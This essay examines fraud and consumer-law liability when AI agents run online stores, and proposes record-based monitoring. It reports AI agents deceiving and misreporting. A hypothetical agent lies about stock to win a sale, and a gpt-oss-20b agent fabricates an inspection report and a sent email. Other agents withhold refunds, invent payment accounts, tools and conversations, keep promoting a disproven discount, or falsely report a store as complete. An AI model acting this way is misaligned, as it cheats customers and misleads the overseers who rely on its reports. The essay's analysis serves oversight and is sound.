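Fraud is harder to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Mail and Wire Fraud* lists the elements as the use of mail or electronic communications, a scheme to intentionally defraud someone of money or property, and a material deception. Prosecutors must prove a specific intent to defraud, according to *Intent to Defraud*, a page from the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual, so a false statement that results from a misreading is not fraud.

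A shopkeeper who never checks stock is a borderline case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (1982) accepted that recklessness could be enough for mail fraud, but distinguished it from negligence. A shopkeeper who forgets to check one lamp is negligent, while one who posts 1,000 "in stock" claims without caring whether any of them is true looks reckless.

The false refund promise is the most obviously dishonest of the four, but the customer had already paid when the shopkeeper made it, so it isn't the easiest to prosecute. If the shopkeeper planned from the start to keep the money, the promise is part of the scheme because it keeps the customer from complaining. The Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. Sampson* (1962) that reassuring letters sent after the money has arrived can further a fraud in this way. If the shopkeeper took the order honestly and decided only later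 to keep the money, prosecutors would need to argue that the shopkeeper obtained something by making the promise, such as the customer's decision not to dispute the charge.

### Lying to win a sale after *Kousisis*

A seller can commit fraud even if the customer receives something worth the price. Lower courts had disagreed on this until the U.S. Supreme Court settled it in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025).

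Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting contractor that won work on two Philadelphia landmarks. The contracts required part of the money to go to a disadvantaged business. Kousisis promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from one, but he used the business only to pass invoices along for a small fee. The painting was satisfactory, and the contractor made a gross profit of more than $20 million. The defence argued that Pennsylvania had received what it paid for, so nobody had defrauded it of money.

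All nine justices upheld the convictions, though they didn't all agree on the reasoning. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the Court, described the crime as "intentionally lying to induce a victim into a transaction" that will cost the victim money or property. The government doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to leave the victim poorer.

This removes two excuses a dropshipper might offer. One is that the lamp was worth $40. If the shopkeeper knowingly lied that the lamp was brass to get the order, sending a plastic lamp of equal value doesn't excuse the lie. The other is that the store refunds anyone who complains. Barrett's opinion treats a fraud as complete once the deception has caused the victim to hand over the money, so a plan to return it later doesn't seem to excuse the fraud.

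The lie must still be material, and the Court left open what that means for wire fraud. Under the traditional test, a statement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do, or if the defendant knew or should have known that this customer would. Under a stricter test, which the government itself proposed, the statement must go to the essence of the bargain. "Ships in 48 hours" passes the traditional test fairly easily. It probably passed the stricter test for people buying masks in April 2020, but it is doubtful that it would for someone buying a desk lamp. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the opinion, doubted that even Kousisis's lies were material, because the promise about suppliers was one of many obligations in contracts of more than a thousand pages.

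### The argument that an agent's lie is fraud

Suppose the agent is running the store again. At noon it reads that the supplier has discontinued the lamp. At 12:05 a shopper asks whether the lamp is available. The agent writes in its reasoning that admitting the truth would lose the sale, and it replies, "Yes, it's in stock and ships tomorrow." The shopper pays $40.

The argument that this is fraud, and that the operator committed it, goes as follows:

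1. The agent's statement was false.
2. The statement was material, since the shopper asked about it before paying.
3. The agent knew the statement was false.
4. The agent made it in order to get the $40.
5. Anyone who knowingly makes a false, material statement to get money commits fraud.
6. The agent was acting for the operator, so its knowledge and purpose count as the operator's.

Whether the statement was false and whether it was important are ordinary questions of fact. The general principle about lying for money follows from *Kousisis*, though it applies only to people and companies. The remaining disputes are whether software can know or intend anything, and whether the law attributes the agent's state of mind to the operator.

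### Does a model have intentions?

An AI agent's lies can show much of what people mean by a purpose, whether or not the model experiences anything. An operator could test for this by asking the same agent about the discontinued lamp in two conversations, once as a shopper who hasn't paid and once as a researcher who is only compiling a list. If the agent repeatedly lies to the shopper and tells the researcher the truth, the lie depends on whether there is a sale to make. On one view, a language model only produces likely text, so it can no more intend to cheat a customer than a misprinted price tag can. That comparison is weak because a price tag doesn't change with the circumstances.

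Courts can't directly observe intent in humans or AI agents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proof of Fraudulent Intent* explains that prosecutors may prove intent through the totality of the circumstances, including statements and conduct. An agent's logs can provide more detailed evidence of both than a human defendant usually leaves.

In 2025, Andon Labs asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-20b for a safety inspection report that didn't exist. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had no such file and couldn't send email, and it also wrote, "But we can say we did". It then sent a link to a nonexistent document, made up the inspection findings, and claimed to have emailed a copy.

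That is good evidence of a knowing falsehood but not of fraud, because the agent wasn't trying to get money. Andon Labs concluded that nearly all the deception it found in its real shops involved inventing something to please a customer. The refusals in Vending-Bench come closer to fraud, since Claude Opus 4.6 linked not paying a refund to saving money.

The same inspection trace also shows why a court should be careful with a model's written reasoning. The model repeatedly called the material a "placeholder" or a "summary", and seemed to partly treat those labels as making it acceptable. Written reasoning can also omit whatever produced the answer. One incriminating sentence is therefore weaker evidence than the agent repeatedly making the same choice in the store's favour when it had the correct information.

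### What if the operator didn't know?

An operator may have set up the lamp store in good faith and learned of the lie only when a customer complained. Whether this helps the operator depends on the legal claim.

A seller who didn't know about a delay still owes the refund, even when a drop shipper caused the delay. Ignorance gives the seller only partial protection against a civil penalty, because a court could infer from many unread complaints in the store's inbox that the seller knew.

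Real ignorance is a good defence to a criminal fraud charge, but some operators only look ignorant. One who writes "never tell a customer that an item is unavailable" has told the agent to lie. Federal criminal law treats someone who wilfully causes another to do a criminal act as if that person had done it, so acting through software shouldn't be a defence. Another operator might suspect what the agent is doing and switch off the alerts to avoid finding out. That can be wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An operator who fails to check out of laziness doesn't meet that test.

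An operator may also learn of a problem only after sales have begun. If the operator reads about it in the log on Tuesday and leaves the listing up, Wednesday's sales are much harder to describe as the agent's mistake.

### Whose state of mind counts

To decide whether fraud occurred, American courts look for a human being's state of mind. They can convict a company of fraud because of what an employee intended, if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A model is not an employee, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The operator is therefore responsible for what the program does, but a court cannot attribute intent to the operator through the program as it could through an employee.

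The best-known decision on a program's "knowledge" is *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Automated trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange, Quoine. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and intended, and found no knowledge of a mistake.

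That approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, as the trading software did. It works less well for the lamp agent, which composes replies that nobody wrote or foresaw. If the court looks only at what the operator was thinking, it may find a vague wish to make money but no lie.

Two questions remain unsettled in the United States. The first is whether a company "knows" what its agent has read. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court added together what different employees knew, but counting a supplier's notice that only software has processed would extend that reasoning. For civil penalties this may not matter much, because the notice is itself an objective circumstance from which knowledge could be inferred. The second question is whether a court could combine an agent's lie with an operator's general desire for profit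 and find an intent to defraud. Courts have been much more reluctant to piece together intent than knowledge.

Under current law, the argument for fraud fails at its last step if the operator really didn't know what the agent was doing. A court could still find that the store deceived its customers and order refunds. But there may be no crime, even if the agent's logs contain reasoning that would be enough to convict a human clerk. This gives a cynical operator a reason not to read the logs, which is the strongest argument for judging sellers by what they should have known.

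### Project Vend: a shop that made mistakes against itself

Mistakes explain much of what has gone wrong in real shops run by AI. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, researched products, set prices and took requests from employees over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

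For a time, Claudius told customers to pay through a Venmo account that it had made up. This would look like a scam to a customer, but the shop gained nothing from it, since any payment would have gone to a stranger or nowhere. Landymore, in *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known*, instead reports that the agent itself sent money to the invented account. The first version is Anthropic's, and it is more reliable because Anthropic ran the shop.

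Landymore, citing The New Yorker, reports that customers also complained about unfulfilled orders. Claudius responded by emailing Andon Labs' management to complain about an employee's "concerning behavior". Around the same time, it invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. The next morning it promised to deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claudius had no way to keep that promise, but making it isn't evidence of a plan to cheat anyone.

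Who benefited from Claudius's mistakes is better evidence of whether it was cheating than how strange the mistakes were. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, handed out discount codes and gave some products away. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. A cheating shopkeeper's "errors" would tend to favour the shop, and most of these favoured the customer. This test has limits. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made the model too generous, so a model more inclined to seek profit could make equally honest mistakes that favoured the shop.

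Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes several changes that reduced the errors. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran the shop with a system for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and could see what each item in stock had cost. When somebody requested a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time before replying. In the first phase, it had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic date straight away. The new quotes had higher prices and longer waits, but were more realistic. A person still had to approve purchases.

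These results suggest that many baseless promises came from a missing procedure rather than a wish to deceive. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

One improvement let the agent create payment links and collect money before it ordered anything. This protected the shop from non-payment but shifted risk to the customers, who, like the lamp buyer, would be paying for something the store didn't yet have.

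Adding a second agent as a boss provided little control. The "CEO", Seymour Cash, approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. An operator who hopes to prove good supervision should be wary of relying on another copy of the same model, because Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots.

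Both agents also nearly agreed to a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. They hadn't set out to break the law, and they cancelled as soon as a member of staff told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. A store's agent could be just as unaware of the 30-day rule, but the operator couldn't expect the FTC to excuse the mistake.

### Eight orders that o3 didn't know it had

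AI Digest runs the AI Village, where several AI agents work on shared goals with their own computers while the public watches. In the summer of 2025, four of them competed to make the most profit from merchandise stores. They used Printful, which prints designs on products and ships them to customers. The organiser then checked the agents' Printful accounts and posted the results, which AI Digest's *Holiday* reproduces.

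| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

OpenAI's o3 believed it had no orders. The organiser suspected that o3 and Gemini hadn't looked at their order pages recently and that Opus had misread its own.

In a summary on another page of the same site, AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 credits Opus with 40 orders and o3 with none, and says that Gemini never managed to list a product. The organiser's figures are more reliable because they come from the accounts, and Gemini couldn't have sold $106 of merchandise without listing any. A human editor's note to Gemini 2.5 Pro's article, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, confirms that Gemini did list a product. Its store was up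 13 days before the contest ended, and it uploaded its T-shirt five days before the end. Claude's summary probably repeated what the agents believed at the time, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies.

Gemini's article was wrong too. In it, Gemini described a last-minute scramble to list the shirt on another site and blamed software bugs for problems that the editor attributes mostly to Gemini's misclicks. Gemini also wrote that it was stunned to learn of its four sales. Together, o3 and Gemini had 12 of the contest's 44 orders, so more than a quarter of the orders went to stores whose agents thought nobody was buying.

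Printful could make and ship the goods without an agent noticing the sale. The lamp store has no such protection if its agent must place each supplier order. If the agent missed eight orders, the store would be holding $320 and eight customers would have nothing. The bank account would look the same as if the agent had stolen the money. Asking the agent afterwards wouldn't show which had happened, since o3 would have sincerely denied having any orders.

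At least one false claim in the contest was more than an innocent error. Opus advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%, but o3 tested the checkout and published an article explaining that the discount didn't exist. According to the machine-written summary, Opus then presented the exposure as part of the mystery. The discount may have begun as a misunderstanding, but an agent that keeps promoting a claim after seeing it disproved has moved towards deceit. The summary got three sales records wrong, so judging Opus fairly would require the original messages.

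Andon Labs reached a similar view of its office shops. Its agents sometimes gave customers false information about special orders, mostly by accident, because the correct facts no longer fitted in the model's context window or the agent hadn't used a tool to check. They usually apologised and corrected themselves when challenged. However, an agent running GPT-5 described a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and when an employee questioned this, it gave the tool's name and a list of inputs instead of correcting itself.

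### Why the operator answers first

The operator is nearly always the right party for a customer to pursue for a $40 refund, because the operator made the offer through the agent and received the money.

Contract law dealt with automated sellers long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, defines an electronic agent as an automated means of acting without a person's review. Under the Act, such agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act prevents a party from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to that party. So if the lamp agent accepts an order at 3 a.m., the operator can't cancel it just because no person reviewed it. Neither law determines whether a false statement in the contract was fraudulent.

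*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement to a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The British Columbia tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

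Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and it didn't need to find that anybody had lied. It also held that Moffatt didn't have to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website. The small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but a lamp store with an accurate listing would face the same argument if its agent misinformed customers in chat.

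California has since barred one version of Air Canada's defence. Some AI developers had tried to argue that the AI system, not the company, caused the harm, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't defend a civil case by asserting that it caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

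The law creates no new right to sue and doesn't impose automatic liability. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presents it as a guardrail for accountability. The lamp store could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that the supplier was partly to blame. The law also doesn't treat an agent's reasoning as the operator's intent, so a customer alleging fraud would still have to prove that somebody at the store had the necessary state of mind.

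### When a marketplace or model developer might pay

A marketplace will often refund the customer under its own guarantee and recover the money from the store, but this does not by itself make it legally responsible for the store's lie. The marketplace may itself be responsible when it does more than host the listing, as Amazon did by writing offers for its "Buy for Me" service.

The federal INFORM Consumers Act also helps customers and regulators find the operator, by requiring marketplaces to collect and verify identity, bank and contact details from sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over 12 months. With 500 orders in its first month, the lamp store would reach both thresholds. The law doesn't cover a store that sells on its own website. If that store gives only an email address that the agent answers, the customer may not be able to find out whom to sue.

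The model's developer is further removed from the sale. It didn't write the lamp listing, choose the supplier or receive the $40, and its terms of service usually make the operator responsible for how the model behaves in the store. A customer could argue that the developer knew the model tended to withhold refunds and sold it for running shops anyway. The published Vending-Bench results would help support that argument. But American product liability law mainly covers injuries and damage to other property, and courts are reluctant to apply it to purely financial losses.

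Regulators can also accuse a toolmaker of giving others the means to deceive. The FTC did this in 2024 against Rytr, whose writing software could generate detailed fake reviews, and obtained an order. The agency set the order aside in December 2025, so it now seems unlikely to bring such a case against the maker of a general-purpose model.

A bill before Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would put more responsibility on developers by treating AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would allow the federal government, states and individuals to sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. An operator that substantially modified or misused a system could also be liable. In a lamp case, the parties would probably argue over whether the model was defective or the operator had caused the problem by telling it to maximise the bank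 balance without mentioning refunds.

The European Union has gone further by explicitly covering software, including AI, in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data. If a substituted lamp catches fire because an AI system in it was defective, the developer of that system could be liable. The directive does not compensate a customer whose lamp never arrives, so that customer has to pursue the seller. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

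## Signs of failing fulfilment in an agent's records

An operator who wants to know whether an agent ordered a lamp or paid a refund has to compare records that usually sit in different systems. The agent's messages are a poor guide on their own. Suppose a customer pays for a lamp on July 1 and then receives three messages:

- July 3: "Thanks for your order. We're preparing it now."
- July 9: "There's a short delay at our supplier."
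- July 16: "We've approved your refund. Please allow ten days."

An honest store could send any of these messages. But the supplier discontinued the lamp on June 28, the agent never placed a supplier order, and by August the payment company has received no refund instruction. If separate software answers customers, it may not have had access to the supplier orders, so a person who read that software's whole log might find nothing wrong.

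### The records to join

| Record | What the operator learns from it | Best source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listings | What the page promised when the customer paid | Dated copies from the shop software |
| Supplier confirmations | Which items the supplier will ship, and at what price | The supplier's messages or feed |
| Orders | Who paid, and whether a supplier order followed | The shop and the supplier's order system |
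| Carrier scans | When the carrier received the parcel | The carrier |
| Messages | What the agent told the customer, and when | Email and chat logs |
| Refunds | Whether the money went back | The payment company |
| Cash | What the store could pay today | Bank and payment accounts |

The product code links a listing to its confirmation, and the order number links almost everything else. The FTC staff guide suggests that sellers document how they monitor inventory, match their buying to demand and cancellations, and tell drop shippers what they need. Dated records linked by product code and order number would provide most of that documentation.

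The agent's own notes shouldn't be used to fill in any of these rows, because agents can be badly wrong about their own stores. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) had models run a simulated online clothing shop. In four of nine year-long attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a background process was running the store, and waited instead of working. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol declared the store complete on day 185 of 365 and stopped.

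A simulation closer to the lamp store comes from Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MerchantBench*. Their agents dropship for a year, and each customer order triggers an immediate purchase from the supplier. The cash leaves at once, while late shipments, refunds and bad reviews appear later. Between 9.2% and 19.1% of orders went wrong, depending on the model and the software around it, compared with 12.5% for three people with no experience of online selling. (The count includes cancellations and returns, so it isn't a rate of seller misconduct.)

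Agents differed in whether they responded to bad outcomes. In the runs that Shi and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol traced bad outcomes to the product responsible and replaced it, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds. In another run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store couldn't recover, and it took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. A real shop would keep taking money while its agent did nothing, so something other than the agent has to monitor the records.

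### Six measures and their formulas

| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Listings per confirmation | Active listings ÷ listings with a current supplier confirmation |
| Unplaced orders | Paid orders without a supplier order ÷ paid orders |
| Late dispatch | Orders with no carrier scan by the promised date ÷ orders due for dispatch |
| Refund gap | Refunds promised − refunds paid, in dollars |
| Repeated replies | Near-identical replies to different complaints ÷ all replies to complaints |
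| Customer money ratio | Customer money held ÷ cash available |

The first measure is of little use unless confirmations expire. If 3% of items sell out each day, a store should renew its confirmations every three days to keep no more than one in ten out of date.

The late-dispatch measure counts orders instead of averaging delays because an order that never ships has no dispatch date. An average over shipped parcels would leave out the worst cases and could even improve as the store abandoned more orders.

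The refund gap should be calculated from the money that reached customers. Raghuvanshi and colleagues score returns this way, with credit proportional to the share of the customer's money that the agent refunded. This matters because their agents often handled a return but offered less than the full amount. The customer refused, the deadline passed, and the store paid a fine that left it worse off than a full refund would have.

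Software can remove names, dates and order numbers from replies, then count two replies as near-identical if, say, 90% of the remaining words match. This test will miss repeated replies if the model rewords each one. A stronger test lists the action that each reply promises and checks whether it happened.

Customer money held is the total that customers have paid for orders the store has neither shipped nor refunded. If this total exceeds the store's available cash, the store can't refund everyone who is waiting.

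### Six weeks at the lamp store

Suppose the store now sells many products at the lamp's prices and promises to ship within a week. It starts with 200 listings, all confirmed by the supplier's feed. The agent adds more on each of the first five Sunday nights, but the feed still confirms only the original 200. Each listing brings in an average of one order every ten weeks, and one in five unconfirmed items is unavailable.

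The agent ships everything it can get by Sunday and leaves the other orders open. Customers complain a week after the promised date, and the agent sends each of them the same message promising a refund, which it never pays. The operator withdraws all cash above $1,000 at the end of each week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active listings, Sunday night | 300 | 500 | 700 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
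| Current confirmations | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Paid orders | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Listings per confirmation | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Unplaced orders | 0% | 7% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 16% |
| Late dispatch | 0% | 0% | 7% | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Refund gap | $0 | $0 | $0 | $80 | $320 | $720 |
| Repeated replies | no complaints | no complaints | no complaints | 100% | 100% | 100% |
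| Customer money ratio | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Listings per confirmation rises at the end of week 1, before anyone has paid for an item the store can't get. Unplaced orders rise in week 2. By then two customers have paid $80 for such items, but the store could still refund them before they noticed. Late dispatch rises in week 3, after the store has broken its promise. The refund gap and the repeated replies appear only after customers complain.

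By the end of week 6, 48 customers have paid $1,920 for goods that nobody has ordered from a supplier, and the store has $1,000. An operator looking only at sales would have seen weekly revenue climb from $800 to $4,000.

The order in which the signs appear depends on the cause. If a supplier with valid confirmations closes suddenly, the first measure stays at 1 until those confirmations expire, so unplaced orders rise first. If a store takes many preorders and spends the money on advertising, the customer money ratio can rise above 1 while every listing has a confirmation.

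### Innocent explanations

None of these signs proves deception, and each has at least one ordinary explanation that the operator can check.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many listings per confirmation | One supplier contract covers a whole catalogue | Ask the supplier about 20 random listings |
| Unplaced orders | The supplier takes orders in daily batches, or approvals are waiting | Find the oldest unplaced order and whether the item was available that day |
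| Late dispatch | The carrier missed a scan, or a storm closed the depot | Ask for the supplier's handover record and look at its other parcels |
| Refund gap | The bank is still processing the refunds | Look for the payment company's reference number |
| Repeated replies | One real delay affected many customers | See whether the promised action followed |
| High customer money ratio | A marketplace is holding the store's earnings | Add the held balance and see whether it can pay for refunds |

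The check on repeated replies is the most useful for detecting stalling. An honest store whose supplier has had a flood should also send everyone much the same message, but it then sends the lamps or refunds, which the store in the six-week example does not.

A high customer money ratio is the hardest sign to interpret because it can look the same whether or not the seller intended to deliver. Stripe's *Managing credit risk for platforms and marketplaces* describes sellers who intend to deliver but run out of money, which it treats separately from fraud. Visa's *Payment Facilitator and Marketplace Risk Guide* (2021) describes others who never intend to deliver and disappear with the proceeds before customers start asking questions. To distinguish the two, the operator or an investigator can check what the supplier had told the store by the time the agent accepted each order. If the agent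 read at noon that a product was discontinued and sold ten more that afternoon, a cash shortage doesn't explain those sales.

### What payment companies can see

A payment company sees sales, refunds and disputes, but usually not supplier confirmations. The Visa guide tells payment companies to investigate sudden jumps in sales and to ask whether the seller could afford a rise in disputes. Stripe lists as warning signs dispute rates above 0.75%, negative balances, and a large increase in refunds, such as 200% over the previous week or month.

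At the lamp store, the refund sign would flag an honest agent and miss the one in the table. An honest agent with the same stock problem would refund $80 in week 2 and $240 in week 3, a rise of exactly 200%. The agent in the table refunds nothing, so its refund rate looks perfect.

Disputes do catch it in the end, but late. Shopify's *Fraud and dispute monitoring programs* gives the ratio that Visa's current programme uses:

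(disputes + fraud reports) ÷ all captured payments.

If the first two customers still owed money dispute their payments in week 7, and the store takes another 100 payments that week, the dispute ratio rises from 0 to 2% about six weeks after listings began to outpace confirmations. The rise could come much later, since customers can usually dispute a payment for up to 120 days, and in some cases 540.

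Sellers can also lower a ratio by adding small transactions. Visa reports rare cases in which sellers ran large numbers of one- and two-cent payments on prepaid cards to keep their rates under its limits.

### The five traits of abusive dropshippers

A marketplace or customer can look for traits in the shopfront itself. From their forum threads, Arunasalam and colleagues derived five that they associate with abusive dropshippers:

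1. Products from many unrelated categories.
2. Few items from any one brand.
3. Many brands without trademarks.
4. A seller located in a different country from its customers.
5. Low prices.

The first three help a seller survive complaints. If one brand objects, the seller loses only a few listings. Abusive dropshippers have nowhere to take returns, so they often refund customers and let them keep the item, and low prices limit that loss.

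The researchers haven't tested whether these traits identify abusive sellers. Their forum data contains no figures such as a typical price or number of brands, so there are no thresholds to apply. A test would need a list of sellers already known to be abusive or compliant, which only the marketplaces could supply. A seller who knew the traits could change their shopfront to avoid them.

These traits could also cause false alarms, because an honest dropshipper with proper supplier agreements could sell cheap, unbranded goods in several categories from abroad. The traits seem more useful for choosing which stores to ask for a supplier agreement than for deciding which to suspend.

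Matching addresses would give stronger evidence. Arunasalam and colleagues suggest that Amazon could compare the addresses of a seller's customers in Mexico with the delivery addresses on orders placed at its US site. If the addresses match repeatedly, somebody is probably buying from US sellers to fill the Mexican orders. This check works within one company, but it would miss a seller who lists on one marketplace and buys from another, unless the two marketplaces shared records. It also fails for a store with its own website.

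### Why most flagged stores may be honest

Even an accurate test will mostly flag honest stores if few stores are at fault. Suppose 2% of a marketplace's 10,000 stores are failing their customers, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test would flag 180 failing stores and 490 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stores at fault | 180 | 20 | 200 |
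| Honest stores | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged store is at fault is

180 ÷ (180 + 490) = 27%.

A detector's flags are less reliable when bad stores are rare. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that investigates websites for many types of scam. The system was right more than 96% of the time in a test on 1,551 scam sites and 1,500 honest ones. Suppose a detector misclassifies 4% of scam sites and 4% of honest ones. In that test, about 96% of its flags would be right, because about half of the sites were scams. Among the 10,000 stores, it would catch 192 bad ones and wrongly flag 392 honest ones, so only 33% of its flags would be right.

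Complaint counts don't reliably distinguish fraudulent stores from legitimate ones. *ScamFerret* (2025), a detector built on a language model, wrongly flagged legitimate sites that had many negative reviews as scams.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the marketplace applied an equally accurate, independent test to the 670 flagged stores, about 162 bad stores and 25 honest ones would fail both, so 87% of the stores still flagged would be bad. But two tests aren't independent if both tend to flag new shops. Asking for a supplier confirmation is a better second step because it uses evidence that isn't on the shopfront.

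The problem is less serious for an operator checking one store, who would lose a few minutes to a false alarm. A marketplace that suspended all 670 stores would interrupt 490 honest businesses.

### Blocking unconfirmed listings

The simplest response to the earliest sign is to take no payment for an item without a current confirmation. In the six-week example, this would have prevented all 48 failures, but the store would also have lost 192 orders that it managed to fill, worth $4,224 before advertising. The operator can recover some of that loss by leaving the pages up with the "Buy" button disabled and asking suppliers first about the items that people try to order.

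The closest real-world test is Anthropic's office shop, where mandatory checks made quotes more realistic but also led to higher prices and longer waits. The test didn't measure how many failed orders a block would prevent.

A fixed script can apply the block. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also ran a scripted shopkeeper, which met their pass mark in 97% of test cases, compared with 49% for the best model. Most of the score depended on profit, and they don't report the script's dispatch record separately. The result therefore supports using scripts for routine shop work in general more than for shipping.

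### Holding preorder money

When the customer money ratio rises, customers' money should be kept where the operator can't spend it. Stripe advises platforms to hold payouts until delivery when sellers don't provide goods immediately, and to consider asking larger sellers for proof of inventory. The law firm Perkins Coie says a longer gap between payment and fulfilment is one of the common events that let a payment company demand a reserve.

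According to its *Credit Account Review Process*, the payment company Stripe may ask users for their bank balances and financial statements because it is liable for refunds and disputes when they take payment and can't fill the orders. Stripe also recommends charging customers as close as possible to the date they receive the goods.

Holding all customer payments until delivery strains the operator's cash flow. For 100 lamp preorders, the operator has to find $1,800 for the supplier and $1,500 for advertising from other funds. With an account restricted to supplier payments and refunds, the operator has to find only the $1,500 for advertising. This protects customers nearly as well, although money already sent to a supplier who fails is lost.

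Holding the money clearly prevents the operator from spending it elsewhere. How much it reduces losses is less clear, because the advice comes from companies that bear the risk and none of them gives before-and-after figures.

### Paying refunds automatically

A script can cancel and refund any order that passes its dispatch date with no carrier scan and no valid delay notice. The main cost is mistaken refunds on orders that the carrier collected but didn't scan. For a lamp, such a refund turns a $22 gain into an $18 loss.

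Refunds for damaged or wrong goods are riskier to automate because they depend on the customer's evidence. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) draws on interviews with merchants and platform workers who deal with refund claims supported by AI-generated evidence. Among other topics, it covers how merchants decide whether to refund a suspicious claim at once or contest it. A store can avoid most of this risk by automating refunds only for orders that never shipped, which it can verify from its own records.

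Research on buyer guarantees offers some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. *Reputation and Regulations* reports that eBay's guarantee led sellers to improve and low-quality sellers to leave at a higher rate, and estimates that it raised the total welfare of buyers and sellers by 2.9%.

Eachnet, an early Chinese counterpart of eBay, began covering buyers for up to 3,000 yuan per purchase in October 2001. Eleven months later, it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan with a 100-yuan deductible. *More Trusting, Less Trust?* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2013) used the change to compare purchases with different levels of cover. More generous protection was associated with fewer positive ratings, more official warnings to sellers, fewer completed sales and slower growth. The paper's explanation is that protected buyers pay more readily, which attracts dishonest sellers in particular.

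The difference may be partly due to who pays for the refund. Eachnet reimbursed buyers itself, while a seller it found guilty received a warning with no fine and had to leave only after three warnings. An automatic refund from the lamp store's own account removes the gain from not delivering. The Eachnet result is therefore weak evidence against such refunds and stronger evidence against marketplace guarantees that let the seller keep the money.

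### Sending cases to a person

The remaining cases, such as a disputed delivery or a second complaint about the same order, need judgement. Reviewing the 18 customers with unpaid refund promises in week 6 would take an hour and a half, at five minutes each. Visa recommends a case-management system that records what staff did about each alert. Such a system also prevents an agent from closing a case by declaring it solved.

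People seem better than AI agents at routine obligations. In *StoreBench*, experienced human sellers shipped 96% of orders on time and handled 93% of returns. Their average on these two measures was 0.944, against 0.852 for the best model. The comparison somewhat favours the people, since they could retry a task once and the researchers counted one selected result. They also ran the whole shop, with up to 12 hours for each task, so the result doesn't show what a reviewer would catch in five minutes.

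Good evidence should make the review faster. The reports from Kaur and colleagues' system list each finding with its source, and twelve domain providers said this helped analysts confirm cases more efficiently. For the lamp store, the equivalent is a one-page timeline of the order, built from the joined records. A second AI agent is a weaker reviewer than a person, given how little the AI manager helped in Anthropic's shop.

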